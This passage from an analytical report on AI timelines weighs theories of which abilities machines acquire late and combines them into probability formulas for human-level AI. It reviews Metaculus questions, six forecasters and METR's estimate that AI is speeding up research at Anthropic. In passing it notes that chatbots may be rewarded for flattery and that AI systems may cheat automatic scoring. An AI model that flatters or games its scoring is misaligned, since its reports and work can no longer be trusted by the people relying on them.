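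He is right about the false comfort. But the jump came with faster hardware, which fits Moravec's theory rather well. In 1998 Moravec blamed slow progress on the computers available to AI researchers, which had stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. He estimated that matching the retina alone would take a thousand times that speed. The breakthrough also covered only part of vision. Fourteen years later, models easily name the objects in a photograph but still miscount them and lose track of a rope.

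### Whether open-ended reasoning remains unsolved

Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs that impressed Moravec, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, planned how to stack blocks in a tiny world with complete rules. They failed outside it because real problems require common sense, which Moravec's followers also consider hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without all the abilities animal brains had already evolved. He writes that reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, is "still very much unsolved".

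Mathematics doesn't refute this directly, because it is a closed field in his sense, with complete rules and results that a computer can check. Most of the evidence from physics doesn't refute it directly either. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations right, but someone had already chosen the questions and defined them well. METR's estimate covers more open-ended work, because improving a language model involves deciding what to try and interpreting messy results. But the AI was speeding up research in which human experts were still involved.

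So his claim still holds if "solved" means that an AI system can replace a scientist or lawyer altogether, but it is much less informative now that AI does a large part of the reasoning those experts used to do. His broader view, that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, has held up less well. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. He could reply that chess had already shown superhuman reasoning to be possible in closed fields, but chess programs could only play chess. The same general-purpose models now write software, do physics and answer legal questions, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that reasoning may not be a general skill.

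His most useful idea is that machines will be late to acquire abilities where judging an attempt is slow, expensive or disputed. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each one, but nobody can tell a model within seconds which of a million legal arguments are good. Unlike the slogan he criticises, this idea can be used to make predictions, and it doesn't need a theory of evolution.

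### What this implies for conversation and psychology

These theories disagree about when machines will acquire social abilities. Moravec put social interaction among the last, along with walking and using one's hands. Erdil's exception for communication suggests that social interaction should come much earlier. Erdil was closer on written conversation, although chatbots were already fluent when he wrote.

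Erdil's exception doesn't extend easily to psychology. Being good at communicating may be useless if nobody else can do it, but guessing what a rival is about to do is useful even if the rival can't guess anything about you. The ability also seems to be old. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes. The apes tended to look at the place where a person in the film falsely believed an object was. Researchers dispute what this means, but if the apes were following the person's belief, the ability may go back more than ten million years. Machines should acquire it late according to Erdil's two conditions, but early according to his point about data, since people have written an enormous amount about what others think and want. He doesn't say how to weigh the two.

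The results described earlier in this report give some idea. The ages and amounts of text in the table are rough judgements.

| Ability | Old in evolution? | Often described in text? | Models' performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding written hints and irony | No | Yes | Best models near or above native speakers |
| Predicting where someone with a false belief will look | Probably | Yes | Near-perfect on standard stories |
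| Working out what another person can see | Yes | Rarely | Median below chance on one large test |
| Hearing mild frustration in a voice | Yes | Rarely | At chance |
| Handling household objects | Yes | Rarely | Mostly fails |

The amount of text correctly predicts all five rows, while the age of the ability mispredicts the false-belief row. The five rows were chosen after the results were known, so they can't prove much. But the two explanations lead to different expectations, because developers can collect more data but can't change how old an ability is. Suppose a company trains a speech model on a million recorded calls, each marked with whether the customer was annoyed. If the model soon detects annoyance as well as people do, the problem was a lack of data, and evolution had little to do with it. If it improves only slowly, that supports Erdil's view that our brains have especially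 good algorithms for such things.

Narayanan's point about feedback applies to a different part of social life, where the effects of a remark appear slowly. A computer can mark a multiple-choice question about irony, and people can rate a chatbot's reply within seconds, though they may reward flattery along with good judgement. But if you criticise a colleague in front of her boss, she may say nothing and become slightly less helpful over the next six months. Nobody records that change as the result of one remark, so no system can learn from it.

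The explanations based on data and feedback therefore both imply that machines will be late to learn how to deal well with particular people over a long time, when much of what matters goes unsaid. Neither explanation can be used to estimate how late. Object recognition, for example, was a hard problem for decades and then improved dramatically in about three years.

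## How the requirements affect forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasters can't know when machines will hear annoyance in a voice or handle eggs reliably, but they can estimate how likely each ability is by a given year. To turn those estimates into a date for human-level AI, they need some simple logic about how the abilities combine.

### The slowest ability and the way round it

If a system has to have every ability on a list, it can't arrive before the last of them does. Write T₁, T₂ and T₃ for the dates when machines reach human level in pragmatics, perception and psychology. If those are the only abilities still missing, the date of human-level AI is

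T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃).

Progress in the two faster abilities doesn't bring forward the date of human-level AI. Someone who counts kitchen work as part of general intelligence, and doesn't expect robots to manage it until 2045, has no reason to change that date if a machine proves the Riemann hypothesis.

Unless, that is, the machine could help to build the robots. AI research is itself a job, and most of it consists of writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results. If AI systems can do all of this without the three abilities, a very large number of them could then work on whatever is still missing. Write R for the date when AI automates AI research, and D for the delay before the automated researchers supply the rest. Then

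T = min(max(T₁, T₂, T₃), R + D).

On this view, the definition of general intelligence may still include the three abilities, but the work of producing these abilities does not require them in practice.

Under the formula, D could still be decades if robots need years of practice in real kitchens. The second route also fails if research requires the missing abilities. An automated researcher that misreads a vague request might spend a week and a lot of money on the wrong experiment, and if that happened often enough, R could not come before T₁.

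### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose each of the three abilities is 80% likely to reach human level by 2032. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the abilities are independent, the chance of having all three by then is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they all arrive in time or none does, the chance is 80%.

Now add the second route. Suppose AI is 60% likely to automate research early enough, and that if it does, it is 75% likely to supply the missing abilities by 2032. That gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If the two routes are independent, human-level AI fails to arrive only if both fail:

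1 − (1 − 0.512) × (1 − 0.45) = 0.73.

| Abilities required, each 80% likely | Direct route only | Either route |
|---|---|---|
| Three, perfectly correlated | 80% | 89% |
| Three, independent | 51% | 73% |
| Ten, independent | 11% | 51% |

With ten requirements the direct route looks nearly hopeless, yet the overall chance is still about even. A long list of things machines can't do is therefore a much better argument against someone who rejects the second route than against someone who accepts it. (A longer list would also give the automated researchers more to do, so the 75% ought to fall somewhat.)

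Independence is unrealistic, though. Faster chips, better training methods and more investment would help with all three abilities at once, and a war, a recession or a treaty would hold all of them back. That makes the direct route more likely to succeed than 51%. But the same shared causes connect the two routes, which makes the second one less useful as insurance. If the direct route has failed by 2032, the reason may well be that AI progress slowed down generally, and then research probably isn't automated either. Suppose the second route still has a 45% chance overall, but only 25% in the cases where the direct route fails. The total is then

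0.512 + 0.488 × 0.25 = 0.634,

or 63% instead of 73%. If the second route works only when the direct one does, it adds nothing and the total stays at 51%. The routes could also compete, for example if companies put all their effort into automating research and neglected robots. If they never succeeded together, the total would be 96%. The same guesses about each route are compatible with anything from 51% to 96%, so two forecasters could agree on all of them and still disagree about the answer.

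### What the forecast is a forecast of

People also disagree about dates because they have different milestones in mind. The four common ones require the three abilities to very different degrees.

| Milestone | Pragmatics | Perception and movement | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Understanding what people want from an experiment | Charts and screens | Little, if the systems mostly work with one another |
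| All remote work | Phone and video calls as well as writing | Speech, and faces on video | Negotiating, selling, managing |
| All work, including physical | Conversation face to face | Handling objects among people | Nursing, teaching small children |
| Matching people in every ability | Everything people do | Everything people do | Everything people do, paid or not |

The wording of a question can change forecasts a lot. In October 2023, Katja Grace and co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. As a group, the researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they didn't give even odds for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should more or less be able to do every occupation, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. Perhaps "task" makes people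 think of translating a paragraph, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse. The dates are badly out of date now, but the gap between them is still a reason to be careful when comparing forecasts that use different words.

### Two public questions, with and without a robot

The forecasting site Metaculus has run two well-known questions for years. One is "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, score 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on an American college entrance exam given images of the pages, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen. The system therefore needs some ability to process images, but it doesn't need a body.

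The other question drops the word "weakly" and adds a robotics task. The system has to assemble a one-eighth scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. It must also answer questions across a wide range of academic subjects, solve programming problems, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify it as a machine and can send pictures and sound.

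| Question | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The medians are a little over three years apart. The robot requirement accounts for only part of that gap, because the second Turing test is also much harder than the first. The late ends of the ranges are nearly seven years apart, so forecasters are considerably less sure about the second system.

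The question "What will be the highest score achieved on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027?" concerns puzzles that require no eyesight, because a program can pass them to a model as grids of numbers. The median forecast is 96.5%, far above the human success rate.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, and the median is 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the system that can build a model car. Different people answered the two questions, and medians can't simply be added, but a fair number of forecasters seem either to expect superintelligence before dexterous robots or never to have compared the two dates.

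These figures were the same in July and October 2026. By October the early end of the first range had already passed, so the crowd may not have updated on the year's results. It has been slow to update before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointing out that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

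### Six forecasters

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, brought together Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Patel had changed his mind two weeks earlier. The table lists their forecasts alongside older ones by LeCun, Hassabis and Matthew Barnett, who worked with Erdil at Epoch AI.

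| Forecaster | Date given | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Automated AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | As good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | All the cognitive abilities people have | 50% by the end of the decade |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years, if not a decade |
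| Barnett | Early 2025 | Abilities sufficient for 30% annual economic growth | 10 to 15 years away |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The spread looks enormous, but no two rows have quite the same milestone.

### Kokotajlo and Patel: automate research first

Kokotajlo's forecast is R + D with a small D. He expects the automation of AI research to speed up progress dramatically, and the other shortcomings of present systems, such as needing much more data than people do, to "melt away relatively quickly" after that. None of the three abilities affects this forecast. If robots still drop eggs in 2027, for example, he would leave that problem to the automated researchers. Kokotajlo allows for some uncertainty about how much research would accelerate, and critics should focus on this estimate because the forecast depends heavily on D.

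Patel used to emphasise a different missing ability, continual learning, which means picking up skills and knowledge on the job, as a new employee does over several months. The subtitle of Patel's June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, named it as a huge bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it puzzling that people could expect human-like AI soon and also be enthusiastic about training models in one skill after another, such as using Excel. If a system that learned as people do were close, there would be little point in such training. Continual learning isn't one of the three abilities, but it matters to the third, because getting to know a particular colleague takes time.

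Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes how models went from barely managing high-school mathematics competitions in 2024 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. He cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 over one summer.

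The philosopher Toby Ord objects that he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields. Patel largely accepts this but says it matters less for AI research, where companies want training methods that work and don't much care whether anyone understands why. Working through a thousand well-defined ideas might be very valuable to an AI company, even though it is of limited interest to a mathematician.

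Patel doesn't think AI has these abilities yet. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. Video editing takes all three abilities, because an editor has to see what is in the footage, hear that a pause has gone on too long and guess when viewers will get bored. A chapter of Patel's June 2026 interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson is titled "Good writing requires theory of mind that AI still lacks". His forecast for 2030 therefore depends on automated researchers quickly giving AI these abilities.

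Patel argues that learning methods are general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at producing images too. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that most of the work is turning a vague goal into something a computer can score without the system cheating. Patel offers several measures that he thinks capture general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters a new video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. These are good measures of learning and reasoning, but a system could improve on all of them and still not notice that a customer sounds fed up. To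 learn that, it would need recordings of fed-up customers. On data, Patel cites a study he helped to fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. That approach may not work for voices or hands, because the recordings they would need to filter don't exist.

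### Erdil and Barnett: ordinary work is the hard part

Erdil has the latest date in the table, but it used to be much later.

| When he gave it | Milestone | Median | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Any job that could in principle be done remotely | 40 years | 2063 |
| Early 2025 | The same | 30 years | 2055 |
| April 2025 | All remote work | 20 years | 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 14 years | 2040 |

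In a podcast that Erdil and Barnett recorded in early 2025, Barnett asked whether Erdil shouldn't "update all the way". A consistent forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If pₜ is the probability they give today and pₜ₊₁ the one they will give next year, then on average

E[pₜ₊₁] = pₜ.

Someone who always revises towards earlier dates has probably revised too slowly each time. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised his view often enough to show a bias. He has since given two more dates, both earlier, which makes Barnett's question harder to dismiss. The dates are for different milestones, though. If "full automation" includes physical work, as it may, his view has moved even further than the table suggests.

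Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, bases his 20-year forecast mostly on revenue. He estimates that people worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year for work that can be done from home, and assumes AI would be doing all of that work once its revenue reached that amount. Extrapolating the chipmaker Nvidia's past revenue growth gives seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down, so he assumes the growth rate will fall by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

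It's easy to redo this with newer figures. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026), revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion a quarter, or about $463 billion a year. The number of doublings left is

log₂(20,000 ÷ 463) ≈ 5.4.

At one doubling a year, revenue would reach $20 trillion in spring 2032. If the next doubling takes a year and each later one takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, revenue would reach that level in about 14 years, around the end of 2040. That is very close to Erdil's new median, although he may have arrived at it another way.

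The threshold is the least certain part. If AI did all this work for a tenth of what people charge, $2 trillion would be enough, and the slowing trend would reach that in mid-2029. Erdil, however, expects AI's advantage over people in speed and cost to shrink as it takes on tasks that involve acting, seeing and keeping track of a long context. He writes that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the sort of online research that agents did in 2025. The shrinking advantage follows from his evolutionary argument about which abilities come late, and would mean that AI systems need about as much computing power as the brains they replace. He expected the world to have that much in about 20 years.

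He also doubts that automated research would be a shortcut, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and their job is messier than writing code. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration from software alone within the decade. By the November 2026 debate he put the chance of a self-sustaining software feedback loop within three years at 10% to 20%, which is a large change but still below Kokotajlo's estimate of above 50%.

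For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and AI that can make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed, so the simpler forms of perception aren't the reason his forecast is as late as 2040. In the podcast, he and Barnett were more concerned about agency, meaning the ability to carry out an ordinary plan and adapt when it goes wrong. Claude had needed about 72 hours to get through one cave in a Pokémon game, even though it had read countless guides to it. Barnett had watched an AI agent make no progress on a website, though he thought a language model could easily have told it what to click. He also proposed assembling IKEA furniture as a test, since nearly everyone can do it and factory robots can't.

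Neither forecast gave much weight to understanding hints, tone of voice or what people are thinking. This is odd for forecasts about ordinary jobs, because many of those jobs consist of dealing with people.

Barnett's forecast also depends on the milestone. He put the necessary abilities 10 to 15 years away, but was only 70% to 80% sure that they would produce 30% economic growth, so his median for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly more.

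### LeCun and Hassabis: something is still to be invented

LeCun gives perception more weight than anyone else in the table does. He compares a child's data with a language model's to argue that general intelligence can't develop without learning from the physical world. His forecast therefore depends on when someone gets world models and planning to work, not on further progress in language models. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and noted that this was hardly different from what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying. People who quote LeCun as a sceptic about timelines tend to leave out this statement. He disagrees with the big AI companies more about the method than the date.

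It's less clear how LeCun should respond to the second route, in which automated researchers find the design. An automated researcher could test ten thousand designs for a network that understands kitchens without understanding kitchens itself, and LeCun's own architecture consists of code and equations. He would need to argue that finding the right design takes the same kind of understanding that language models lack. Language models' mathematical results in 2026 make that harder to argue than it was in 2024.

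Hassabis also thinks one or two breakthroughs may be missing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he named continual learning, better long-term memory and learning from a few examples among the gaps. He also said coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science, where checking an idea may take an experiment. He counts understanding the physical world as part of the goal, and Google DeepMind builds world models for that reason, so perception matters to his forecast, though social understanding seems to matter less. His milestone is one of the more demanding in the table, yet his even odds for 2030 are close to Patel's forecast.

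### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The second route needs evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, and the best outside evidence so far comes from METR, an independent evaluator. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and going through internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

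- METR is unsure of its main estimate, a doubled rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.
- On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Across all developers, the corresponding figure is only 1.4.
- Perhaps 80% of the present acceleration is due to AI, although METR calls this a guess.

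AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". AI is therefore speeding up the work with people still involved, and R has not arrived.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. The gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for everyone is another reason for caution. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

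News reports dropped the qualification about well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) had Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, full stop. For a forecast the difference is crucial. Suppose human-level AI is ten years away at the old pace, that a fraction f of the remaining work is of the kind that speeds up, and that this part now goes s times as fast. If the work has to be done in sequence, the remaining time is

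10 × [(1 − f) + f/s] years.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With f = 1 and s = 2, ten years become five. With f = 1/2 and the same s, they become seven and a half, and even an infinite speed-up of that half would leave five. If the two kinds of work run in parallel and the slow kind would finish last anyway, the speed-up does not shorten the total time, as in the formula with the maximum.

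### Whether faster progress spreads to perception and social judgement

METR's main measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, but were growing about as fast. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or a lag of around two years at one doubling every four months. GPT-6 Astra's results on office software in 2026 are consistent with such a lag. Much of the early difficulty was also fairly mundane. On one benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its developers examined.

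Progress was slower in driving, where Tesla's driver-assistance software was improving by 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes 11 years. METR concluded that when AI automates research or the whole economy probably depends on the last skills it masters, and that METR had data on very few of the skills that might be last.

These measurements test almost no social judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and has no automatic score. AI agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. Even the clean tasks are becoming less useful, because METR considers its horizons unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)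 reports that the skills needed for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

The results described earlier show little evidence that ability in one area spreads to others by itself. GPT-6 Astra is excellent at calculations in theoretical physics but still poor at counting things in pictures, and speech models miss mild frustration in a voice. There are some exceptions, such as Claude answering more of the altered false-belief stories correctly when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to help when the words already contain the information, but the biggest gaps are in other kinds of tasks.

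But the second route depends on automated researchers being able to fix the gaps, not on skills spreading by themselves. For vision, they probably could fix them. Training on a few hundred examples made a Qwen model much better at counting coloured blocks. Finding a weakness like that, generating examples with known answers and retraining the model is a well-specified task, and AI systems could do it for thousands of visual weaknesses at once.

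Progress on manual work would be slower. Automated researchers could train robots in simulation, but someone would eventually have to test whether the robots can handle real eggs without breaking them, and adding more automated researchers wouldn't make each physical test run faster. More robots and better simulators would help, and improving simulators is partly a software problem.

Some kinds of social judgement take longer to learn than others. Detecting a frustrated voice is much like counting blocks once a company has enough labelled calls. But if the consequence of a tactless remark takes six months to appear, each round of learning takes six months, however fast the researcher thinks. Present simulations of people, such as Centaur and the "digital twins", are too unlike real individuals for a system to avoid this delay by practising on them.

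The delay D is therefore likely to be short for seeing what is on a screen, longer for working in a kitchen, and longest for getting on with the same people over several years. The last ability matters for milestones that include remote work, much of which requires it, but not for Kokotajlo's milestone.
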